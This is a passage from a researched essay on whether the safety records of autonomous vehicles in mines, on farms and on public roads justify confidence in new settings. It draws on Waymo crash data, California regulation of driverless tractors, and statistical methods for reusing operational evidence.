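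In an invented example, two tractors have each worked 1,000 hours without hurting anyone. The first met a person twice and the second 2,000 times, and both stopped every time. If the encounters were similar and independent, then with 95% confidence the second tractor's chance of failing to stop is at most about 0.15% per encounter, while the first's could be as high as 78%. Their records look identical if a company reports only hours and injuries.

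The six vineyard robots at Hopland are an extreme case of this. If they work at night for years without injuring anyone, that will be good evidence that they can work safely at night, but almost none about how they would behave among pickers.

The May meeting dealt more with how to get evidence than with results. The agenda, the Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), includes fencing, how close workers come to the machines, and how many tractors one operator should manage. The second day covered simulation, substitute data, ways of collecting data with no people present, and whether to require a "black box" recorder. The reading list, in the Board's *Documents, Comment Letters and Emails Shared with Committee Members* (2025), consisted mainly of papers on regulation and risk assessment, but also included an analysis of past farm deaths,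 an opinion poll, and the Australian farm code that draws on the mining code. A month later, Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025) reported little consensus.

Emily Bryson, a scientist at the state's pesticide regulator, doubted at the March meeting that more data would help. She said agencies would not have the capacity to sift the amount required, and that the technology might have changed by the time they did. Igino Cafiero of the tractor maker John Deere proposed supplementing field data with simulations, which can produce thousands of encounters without endangering anyone. He considers simulations more planned and predictable than field data. Their weakness is that engineers have to imagine each situation first and model its leaves and dust realistically.

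### The growers' reply

Growers and manufacturers argue that waiting for data also leads to deaths. Tractor rollovers are the leading cause of fatal farm accidents, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*. Tim Bucher, who runs the farm software company Agtonomy, once suffered a severe concussion when his own tractor rolled. He says getting the operator out of the seat already saves lives. Larry Jacobs, an organic vegetable grower, says a machine that sprays by itself keeps people away from the chemicals.

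The strongest safety argument for driverless farm machines is that they remove the driver from danger. As with haul trucks that go over an edge, this benefit doesn't depend on how well the software drives. Workers on foot don't get this protection, and they lose a driver who might have seen them.

The growers' other main complaint is that California wants evidence that its own law makes impossible to collect. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice that unions had asked for data from Californian farms and "that data cannot be collected under existing law". In 2022 the state's standards board rejected the manufacturer Monarch Tractor's request to change the rule and told staff to monitor the company's experimental trial. Monarch gave notice of 97 layoffs in November 2025, which made the one trial the board had chosen to follow a very uncertain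 source of evidence.

The rule dates from the 1970s and still requires an operator at the controls of any moving self-propelled farm machine, although Cal/OSHA allows driverless machines where no workers are in the danger zone. As of 31 August 2026, the board had not formally proposed any change.

Miiller is right that the rule distorts the evidence. Any legal record of driverless work in California will come from places without workers, so it will mostly reflect the effect of keeping people and machines apart. But he overstates the impasse. A tractor can apparently drive itself among workers as long as an operator sits at the controls, and it could log every person it detected and every time the operator had to take over. The test would be imperfect because people may behave differently around a tractor with someone aboard. Manufacturers could also test detection in an empty field with dummies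 hidden among the plants.

Data could also come from other places. Bucher says that his company operates freely in every other state, and Little points out that similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides in California. Manufacturers could publish what those machines have encountered and how they responded. When Miiller asked whether trials from outside California would be acceptable, Shutske replied that the question was whether people would trust the data.

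California's staff gave the board four options. The one that would do most to create such a record would require Cal/OSHA to approve each type of autonomous machine before its commercial use, and companies to report accidents and near misses promptly. Miiller objects that hundreds of applications could overwhelm the agency. A second option would allow only light, slow machines among workers. A third would require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing, loosely following the state's system for self-driving cars. The fourth would keep the current rule and rely on case-by-case exemptions, a process that only Monarch had completed by then. The board could require incident reports without having to approve every machine, which would meet much of Miiller's objection and still produce the data that the unions want.

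## What happened when autonomous vehicles moved onto public roads?

Driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. They share those streets with untrained people, so their record is the best evidence so far that autonomy can be safe outside a controlled site. But Waymo did not start in mines, and in November 2026 it took its cars off US freeways after they repeatedly drove into closed lanes.

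### The predicted route

Halder's *Autonomy milestones in other sectors could build trust in AVs*, published by Axios in 2019, predicted that developers would begin with technology that already worked in mines, factories and limited military uses. They would adapt it for closed circuits, such as retirement communities and fixed trucking routes, then for highways, and finally for passenger cars on all roads. Halder hoped that success in places like mines would also ease public worries about driverless cars. He ran SafeAI, a start-up that makes industrial vehicles autonomous, so his forecast put his own company's market first.

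Developers did advance in small steps, as he recommended, but Waymo moved from one city or type of road to the next rather than from one industry to another. In a new city, Waymo first drives with a specialist in the car, then removes the specialist and carries only its own employees, and finally opens the service to the public. Trials on closed courses come before these stages, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

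Waymo also opened roads in a different order, starting with crowded city streets and not offering the public freeway rides until November 2025. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that a year later it had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas.

Freeways look more like haul roads than city streets do, because they have no junctions and almost nobody on foot, but their higher speeds are the main difficulty. Braking distance at 65 mph is about three and a half times what it is at 35 mph, and stopping in a live lane is dangerous. Mobility Engineering's *Silicon Valley Summit Refines Autonomous Safety Thinking* reports that Marta Hall of Velodyne, which made lidar sensors, had heard her engineers call 35 mph a thousand times less complicated than 65. The number is a figure of speech, but Waymo's difficulties on freeways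 suggest that the engineers were right about higher speeds being harder.

Nobody has reached Halder's last step, and by 2019 some developers of road vehicles had stopped aiming for it. At the same summit, Larry Burns, a former head of research at General Motors, said that driving under all conditions was "not even on my radar screen". A couple from rural Pennsylvania, where some roads near their home have no painted lines, doubted that a driverless service would reach them in their lifetime.

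### What a robotaxi service keeps from the mine

A robotaxi service still has a narrow operating domain, though a much wider one than a mine's. The cars stay inside a mapped area, and in California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to approve its limits. Waymo's filing with another state regulator included a written statement and map of the domain that the DMV had approved in November 2025. The mining standard ISO 17757 sets no common format for such a document, so the operating domains of robotaxis are better described than those of haul trucks.

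Weather also limits when autonomous vehicles can operate. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May 2026 because of extreme weather, after some of its cars had driven into flooded areas. A mine that stops its trucks in a storm uses the same safeguard.

Waymo also runs its whole fleet, so it can change the software in every car, or close a type of road to all of them, without asking thousands of separate drivers. A car that cannot interpret a scene can request help from remote staff.

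Remote help works better in mines than on streets. *Self-driving vehicles* (Milford, Anthony and Scheirer, 2020) compares autonomy on and off the road and gives this as one reason mining adopted it early. Few situations in a mine need an immediate response, so a remote operator usually has time to take over. In traffic, remote help is useful only when the car can safely wait for it.

Waymo's taxis are not separated from other road users, and the company lacks most of the control that the owner of a mine or farm has over the site. Cyclists and children carry no transmitters and have had no site induction. Waymo cannot widen a junction, ban double parking or decide when a road crew will close a lane. Stopping is also a less reliable way to stay safe. Paoletto mentions videos of Waymo cars stuck at railway crossings and halted at junctions during a power cut. A haul truck on a private road can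 usually wait where it is, but a stationary taxi may block a train or an ambulance.

On public roads, regulators as well as operators can stop the vehicles. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, another robotaxi company, with immediate effect (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). This power gives the public a safeguard that workers in a mine get mainly from their employer.

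### The record over 271 million miles

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
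|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

The human rates come from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the same areas. They cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for "any reported injury", because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that increase, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer such crashes than human drivers.

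People outside the car benefit too. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, while human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. For cyclists, the figures are nine and 65. The mining record cannot provide this kind of evidence, because mines do so much to keep people on foot away from the trucks.

Better driving probably explains most of the fall in injuries, though some could come from empty cars, as some of the fall in mines comes from empty cabs. A Waymo on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. But airbag deployment depends much less on how many people are aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%. The pedestrian figures also suggest that better driving is the main cause. The published mining data are too coarse to support the same conclusion about mines.

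The safety gain is smallest in crashes that depend most on how other drivers react. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which made up almost half of all its injury crashes. Milford and colleagues had already noticed this pattern in 2020. They found that 86% of documented incidents with autonomous vehicles were rear-end collisions or sideswipes, which they attributed to people misunderstanding what the vehicle was doing. A taxi company can't teach other drivers how its vehicles behave, as a mine can, so it has to make its cars easy for strangers to predict.

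The percentages also depend on the city. Waymo's injury rate varies only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rate differs between the two cities.

### What the comparison leaves out

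Some safety advocates call the data incomplete, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). Analysts quoted by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. This limits where the result applies, but it does not make the comparison with human drivers unfair, since the human rates come from the same cities.

Waymo concedes several gaps in its comparison. It cannot adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Its benchmark is the average of all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

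The estimates are least certain for the most serious crashes, because they are rare. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99% fewer. The count may miss some crashes, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and lists the case as unknown if it cannot get one in time. Two more serious crashes would still leave a 91% reduction, so the conclusion is fairly robust.

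Deaths are too rare to judge the safety of autonomous vehicles by deaths alone. Milford and colleagues put the US rate at about one death per 100 million miles, which implies fewer than three expected deaths over the total distance Waymo has driven. Even a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a 7% chance of no deaths over that distance.

Outsiders can check most of this. US rules require companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and Waymo lists the reports it has used. OpenAutonomy's *Safety Lessons from Billions of Autonomous Miles* contrasts this with mining, where companies rarely publish safety data that would let outsiders compare operators. It also cites the reinsurer Swiss Re's finding that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. OpenAutonomy calls that independent validation, but Waymo describes its work with Swiss Re as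 a collaboration.

The comparison also counts only crashes, so it omits a car that drives through a closed construction zone and hits nobody. This limit became important in 2026.

### Closed lanes, school buses and police signals

In May 2026, Waymo's cars began driving past ramp closure signs and into active freeway work zones. The company suspended freeway service and recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 such incidents, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. After it resumed freeway service, there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

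California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the DMV said the cars had repeatedly entered zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". The DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem. After the restriction, Waymo also stopped its freeway service in other states.

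By the end of the month, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None of the autumn closed-lane incidents had caused a collision or an injury. For now, Waymo has dealt with the weakness in its cars by narrowing their operating domain to exclude freeways, as a mine might by closing a ramp.

These incidents resemble the Western Australian collision at an intersection that existed only in the software. In each case the stored map did not match the real road, but the mine controlled both its map and its roads. On a freeway, a highway agency closes the lane, and Waymo's cars have to infer the closure from signs and cones. Road crews could restore some of the mine's advantage by publishing closures in a form that cars can read, but every crew would have to publish every closure promptly.

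A second recall on the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

Waymo's autonomous cars have had persistent trouble with school buses. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights, and the school district in Austin documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars failed to do so. In one, a car paused and then moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo updated its software late in 2025, but most of the incidents reviewed by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration happened after the update. On 9 November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

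One case in Austin shows how remote support can go wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus and sent its remote staff a query about whether the bus's signals were on. After a helper in Michigan answered "No", the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus.

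Eleven days later a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who was crossing a street near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. It also said that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School*, 2026).

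That is a good argument about braking, but it does not settle whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph there. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating. According to NHTSA, it was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A mine would probably set a speed limit for such a place after one bad near miss. Waymo can do the same, but only for its own cars.

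### A different technical effort

Earlier, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to OpenAutonomy, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled emergency braking in autonomous mode. At 40 mph, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, so there was time to stop. The sensors had worked, but the software misinterpreted their data and Uber had removed a safeguard.

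Milford and colleagues explain why pedestrians are difficult for autonomous vehicles. The software must detect that something is there, recognise it as a person, work out what the person is doing and predict what they will do next. It needs to predict because stopping for everyone who might step into the road would cause constant emergency braking. In 2020, methods that projected a pedestrian's path forward gave useful predictions for only about 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 35 mph travels about 23 metres. Milford and colleagues also gave the example of a traffic officer waving cars onto a detour, which people still interpreted more reliably than software did. In 2026, Waymo had to issue a recall over much the same task.

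Mines mostly avoided this problem by keeping people away, so they had little technology for solving it that they could pass on. Milford and colleagues list other reasons why mining moved first. Mining companies could afford expensive development, and they already used remote operation, which is easier to automate than ordinary driving. A taxi company could not copy these advantages, because they came from the mining business and its sites.

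There was still some exchange between the two fields. Caterpillar helped sponsor the Carnegie Mellon University team that won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a US government race for driverless cars in mock city traffic. Milford and colleagues also describe lidar, radar, cameras and positioning methods that both fields use. But they credit an earlier government race, in 2004, with starting the modern competition to build driverless vehicles, and they don't trace any autonomous road system to a mine.

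More recently, expertise has also moved the other way, from roads to farms. Adityaveer Raswan worked on Waymo's robotaxis and then on driverless trucks before joining Agtonomy, the farm software company. In OpenAutonomy's *From Highways to Haul Roads*, he writes that all these machines perceive, predict, plan and act, in that order. City driving needs software that has learned the behavior of unpredictable people. In a mine, where the other vehicles are known and follow a traffic plan, he thinks conventional planning rules can handle 99% or even 99.9% of operations.

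His figures are an engineer's estimate, and he is recommending road methods to mining companies. But if he is roughly right, a haul truck can have an excellent safety record without the abilities that a self-driving car most needs in a city. Mines are harder in other ways, such as weak GPS and ground that changes every shift, so a robotaxi might not do well in one.

### Trucks that began on private roads

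Driverless trucks on private industrial roads come closer to what Halder predicted. In late 2024 Kodiak, a US company, began using them to carry sand for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico. The trucks ran on private lease roads, which have less traffic than a highway but are less tightly controlled than a mine.

Kodiak tested on Texas highways with safety drivers for years before it removed the driver on private roads. Its competitor Aurora began driverless freight runs on the interstate between Dallas and Houston in 2025 without first deploying at industrial sites. Private roads gave Kodiak an early place to earn money and gain driverless experience, but evidently not every company needed that step.

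There is too little safety data on these trucks to draw many conclusions. Federal crash reporting covers publicly accessible roads, so a collision on a closed lease road may never enter the data that outsiders use to check Waymo's safety. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of crash rates for autonomous and human-driven trucks on the same private roads.

That is a missed opportunity, because a company that runs the same truck and software on both kinds of road could measure directly how much of its safety carries over to public roads. More such comparisons should become possible. California has allowed autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) on its roads with a permit since April 2026, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly (2026).

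### What the roads add to the two readings

Waymo's cars have remained much safer than human drivers on public roads, where they mix with other traffic and the company controls very little of the environment. They have driven enough miles to rule out luck as the explanation for the difference in injuries. Their record is strong evidence that autonomy can be safe outside closed sites.

Experience on public roads is weaker support for trusting autonomy elsewhere because of the mines' record. Other companies built a different machine for roads, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and tested it there for years. They did not get a safe road vehicle by gradually taking away a haul truck's gates and radio network. In 2018, no one could have predicted from the mining record alone that Waymo would do well and that Uber's test car would kill someone.

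The failures of 2026 also all involved temporary changes to the rules or the road: closed lanes, police signals, school buses and floods. These changes are caused by the weather or by people outside Waymo. In a mine, the owner can enter most such changes in the traffic software before a truck arrives. Waymo's cars seem to have become very good at handling ordinary traffic but to remain unreliable at noticing when the normal arrangements no longer apply, and the company still responds to some of these failures by keeping its cars away from such situations.

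## When does a good record in one place justify confidence in another?

A good record justifies confidence in a machine in a new place if the machine has already dealt many times with the situations that matter there, and if it will have the same help it had before. Another mine can come close to meeting these conditions, but a city street can't, although some of what engineers learn in a pit is useful on a road.

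### Expected harm

The harm to expect from a machine depends on how often each kind of situation occurs, how often the machine fails in it, and how bad the failure is. Adding up all the kinds of situation gives

*H* = Σ *pᵢ* × *fᵢ* × *hᵢ*,

where *H* is the expected harm per encounter, *pᵢ* is the share of encounters that are of kind *i*, *fᵢ* is the machine's chance of failing in one of them, and *hᵢ* is the average harm when it does.

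Suppose an autonomous machine works on a closed site where one encounter in a million is with an unexpected person. It fails in 1% of those encounters and in one in ten million of the others. The same machine, unchanged, then moves to a place where one encounter in a thousand is with an unexpected person.

| Kind of encounter | Site: encounters per million | Site: failures per million | New place: encounters per million | New place: failures per million |
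|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected person | 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Everything else | 999,999 | 0.10 | 999,000 | 0.10 |
| All encounters | 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 1,000,000 | 10.1 |

The machine is as good as before, but it fails about 90 times as often. If a failure involving a person does 100 times as much harm as any other failure, the expected harm rises about 900-fold.

The site's record would give little warning of this. If the machine failed with 10% of unexpected people instead of 1%, the site's total would rise only from 0.11 to 0.20 failures per million. Over ten million encounters, that means roughly two failures instead of one, which could easily be chance. In the new place, the same change would raise the rate from 10 failures per million to 100.

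Collecting more data on the site is a slow remedy. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 encounters with unexpected people, all without a failure, to show with 95% confidence that the machine fails in at most 1% of such encounters. Getting those 300 would take 300 million encounters of all kinds on the site but only 300,000 in the new place, where the machine would be tested on members of the public.

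### The case for carrying confidence over

The optimistic argument is that a machine takes its brakes, sensors and software with it, so its chance of failing in a given situation should be similar in both places. An engineer who knows that it fails in 1% of encounters with unexpected people can count how often they appear in the new place and predict the ten failures per million before the machine goes there. The first site's record also covers faults that could happen anywhere, such as a jammed brake or a software crash.

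Engineering methods can also be used in new settings. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems, though engineers must add new methods where machine learning handles perception and decisions. A team that has learned to search for hazards and investigate near misses in a mine can apply those skills on a farm.

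Manufacturers then remove faults one at a time as they gain operating experience. After Caterpillar stopped its trucks from braking for dust, it could make the same improvement to other trucks with the same equipment, whereas human drivers mostly don't learn from each other's mistakes.

A company can also widen the operational design domain gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which cautious early deployment limits the risk while evidence builds up. At each stage, the company calculates a pessimistic estimate of the chance of completing the next period without a failure. Safe operation raises that estimate, which can justify a larger deployment. Waymo also expanded one city at a time, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

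Engineers can give an open system some of the order of a closed site. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the safety of air traffic control to deliberate separation. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake before it causes harm.

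A good record in one place is persuasive evidence about another when engineers know the machine's failure rate in each situation it will meet, and when each step adds only a few new situations. A mine that has kept people away from its trucks has very little data on how the trucks behave around people, and going straight from a pit to a street would add many new situations at once.

### Surroundings built for the machine

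The philosopher Luciano Floridi attributes the success of machines like these to the surroundings people build for them. In a newspaper article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016), he wrote of industrial robots that "we build artificial environments around them to ensure their success". In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, uses "enveloping" for the wider practice of fitting an environment to a machine's limited abilities. For example, a dishwasher comes with its envelope, and a factory is a building tailored to its robots.

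Mines fit Floridi's account closely. Permission lines, transmitters and surveyed roads make the whole pit an envelope, a space arranged to suit the machine. If Floridi is right, we should not expect a haul truck's record to hold on an ordinary street, which lacks these arrangements.

His idea of enveloping can explain the haul truck's success, but it fits driverless vehicles in general less well. In 2011, he argued that they were getting around more easily because their surroundings had become more suitable for machines. Waymo's robotaxis do depend on detailed maps, but they have succeeded in San Francisco without anyone rebuilding the city for them.

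The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, the theory holds that some accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means small failures can interact in ways nobody anticipated. Tight coupling means there is too little time or slack to stop the effects from spreading.

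Keeping things apart makes a system simpler, or more "linear", and the article gives mining as an example of a linear system. Accidents there usually come from the failure of a single component, and they are preventable. An autonomous mine is also fairly loosely coupled, because a truck in trouble can usually stop and wait. If the theory is right, a good record in such a mine is weak evidence of safety on a busy street, which is more tightly coupled.

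However, automation may have made mines less linear. The trucks share software and a radio network, and staff learn what the trucks are doing mainly from screens. The 2019 near miss with two paused trucks resembles the accidents Perrow described, because small problems combined in a way staff had not foreseen.

The same article also gives an example of how surroundings determine the harm from a failure. After the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 4,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic. None were, because other conditions, such as a nearby population or wind blowing toward people, were missing. Counting only deaths would not have shown how often the plants had failed.

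### The rocket that flew too fast

Nancy Leveson, whose accident analysis method applies well to mines, is sceptical of safety records from other settings. Her clearest example is Ariane 5, a European rocket that broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The new rocket built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the value became too large for its 16 bits of memory. The main and backup computers both shut down, as their designers had intended.

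Leveson goes too far in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* when she concludes that software's safe use in another environment "provides no information about its safety in the current one". Ariane 4's flights were good evidence that its software would be safe on any similar rocket that stayed within the same range of speeds, but Ariane 5 exceeded that range.

Her practical recommendation is easier to defend. She accepts that engineers can reuse software if they first analyse its safety in the new system. Comparing Ariane 5's planned trajectory with the software's limits could have exposed the problem, but the project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the requirements.

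In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is safe only in the desert. Similarly, a haul truck can follow its route perfectly and still be unsafe if someone else is on the route.

A good record can also make people less careful. If the record depended on their caution, it can then become out of date even if the machine and the site stay the same. The office in charge of the Titan rocket decided the rocket's software was "mature, stable" and halved its support for monitoring software development and testing. In 1999, an engineer's wrong entry in a software file left a satellite in a useless orbit. Some mine drivers may have made a similar mistake when they trusted a haul truck to stop for them.

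Leveson does not share Perrow's pessimism, though. She and her co-authors argue that he saw safety engineering mainly as adding backup systems, which increase complexity. Engineers can instead remove hazards, simplify a design or separate its parts. On this view, an open environment can become safe, but the evidence for its safety has to come from the new design, not an old record.

### How many miles are enough?

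Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how far autonomous cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety by driving alone. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)*ⁿ*. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *F*, that chance must be at most 5%, so

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*).

Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

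Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate of that size to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths ((1.96/0.20)²), which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles can be enough to show that their rate is acceptable.

The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but that rate will change if the car moves somewhere harder to drive. It also ignores everything engineers knew about the car beforehand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses both problems with a cautious form of Bayesian statistics. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

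An assessor might already be 90% confident, from the design and earlier tests, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The car would then need to drive only 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor were only 10% confident, the car would need to drive 476 million. Good engineering can therefore replace much of this driving, but only if the initial confidence is justified.

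Suppose the car has driven those 69 million miles in one city and its owner wants to use it in another. The extra distance it must drive depends on how sure the assessor is that the new city is no more dangerous.

| Confidence that the new city is no worse | Extra miles needed there without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A 1% doubt that the second city is no worse than the first adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80% confidence, the second city needs more than twice as much driving as the first. This is because the assessor's strong belief in the design applied to the first city, and only the weaker belief that the second is no worse connects the two.

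Zhao and colleagues also found that, beyond a certain point, more safe miles in the first city increase the number needed in the second. An extremely clean record makes it more likely that the first city is unusually easy, so any doubt about the second matters more. The result depends on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but it is reasonable to suspect the same of a mine that has spent years making its roads easy for trucks.

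### Operating domains as probabilities

Checklists such as PAS 1883 list what a machine may encounter but not how often. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why the frequencies matter with the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy would be 94% in a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with those numbers reversed. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy there would be about 90.7%.

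Both testers could get the right answer by reweighting their results to match the real mix. Wiesbrock proposes doing this for much more complex domains, such as railways, by assigning a probability to each kind of situation. The probabilities have to cover combinations of conditions as well as separate ones, because some conditions, such as lightning and high winds, often occur together. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) defines each situation by a set of yes-or-no conditions, and 20 such conditions would give more than a million combinations.

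Reweighting works only if the old record includes every kind of situation that matters in the new place. If a truck has never encountered a child on a scooter, there is no result to reweight. Situations that are very rare in the old record are almost as difficult. In the example at the start of this section, each encounter with an unexpected person would have to count 1,000 times as much, so one encounter that ended safely by luck could distort the prediction.

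*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much credit an old record deserves. In its hypothetical example, one car in one city moves from winter to summer conditions. Difficult scenarios fall from 14% of the total to 9%, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. Even then, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for only about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less credit.

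The numbers are illustrative, and the method is deliberately cautious. But even with the same car, streets and traffic laws, and with conditions getting easier, old evidence counts for only about an eighth as much as new. A move to harder conditions would not satisfy the assumption that justifies giving old evidence even that much weight.

Nobody knows the true mix of situations exactly, either, so *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), also led by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, gives a range instead of a single number for how well a set of tests matches the real domain. The range makes it harder to present a guess about the new place as a precise result.

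### Categories a machine may not share

Descriptions of an operating domain use human categories, such as rain, junctions and pedestrians. Ryan and McDermid of the University of York point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that a learned vision system works with arrays of numbers and may divide the world differently. They show a picture in which one such system labelled street art on a building as a bus. Testing a system thoroughly against a human description can therefore create false confidence.

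The chance of failure in the formula may vary greatly within a category that engineers treat as uniform. People in mines usually wear high-visibility clothing. Suppose the machine in the example fails with 1% of people dressed that way but 10% of people in dark coats. On a street where everyone wears a dark coat, it would fail about 100 times per million encounters instead of 10, even though the descriptions of both places would just list "people".

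Wiesbrock proposes dividing categories until the failure rate is about the same throughout each one, though he admits this can hardly be done systematically. Ryan and McDermid would instead probe the trained system to find where it fails, then design safeguards for those failures. They are unsure how feasible this is, and they do not test it in their short position paper. The difficulty is probably smaller for haul trucks than for robotaxis, because much of a mine's traffic control relies on transmitters and explicit rules instead of learned recognition.

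### From a mine to a mine, a quarry or a street

The table lists five conditions for applying a safety record from one setting to another, with a judgement of how well each move meets them. The quarry entries assume a typical quarry, where customers' trucks drive in to collect stone.

| Condition | Another mine | A quarry | A city street |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine and its software are the same | Usually | Often, perhaps on a smaller truck | No |
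| The record includes the new place's situations many times | Mostly | Not the customers' trucks | No |
| Someone has measured how often each situation occurs there | Possible from site records | Possible from site and gate records | Partly, from traffic data |
| The machine has the same help from maps, roads and trained people | If the owner provides it | If the owner can afford it | No |
| A failure does no more harm | Usually | If visitors stay out of reach | No |

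Even the first condition needs regular checking. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) warns that retraining a learned component may invalidate the earlier case for its safety. A supplier that updates its obstacle detection should therefore not assume the old record still applies, even at the same mine.

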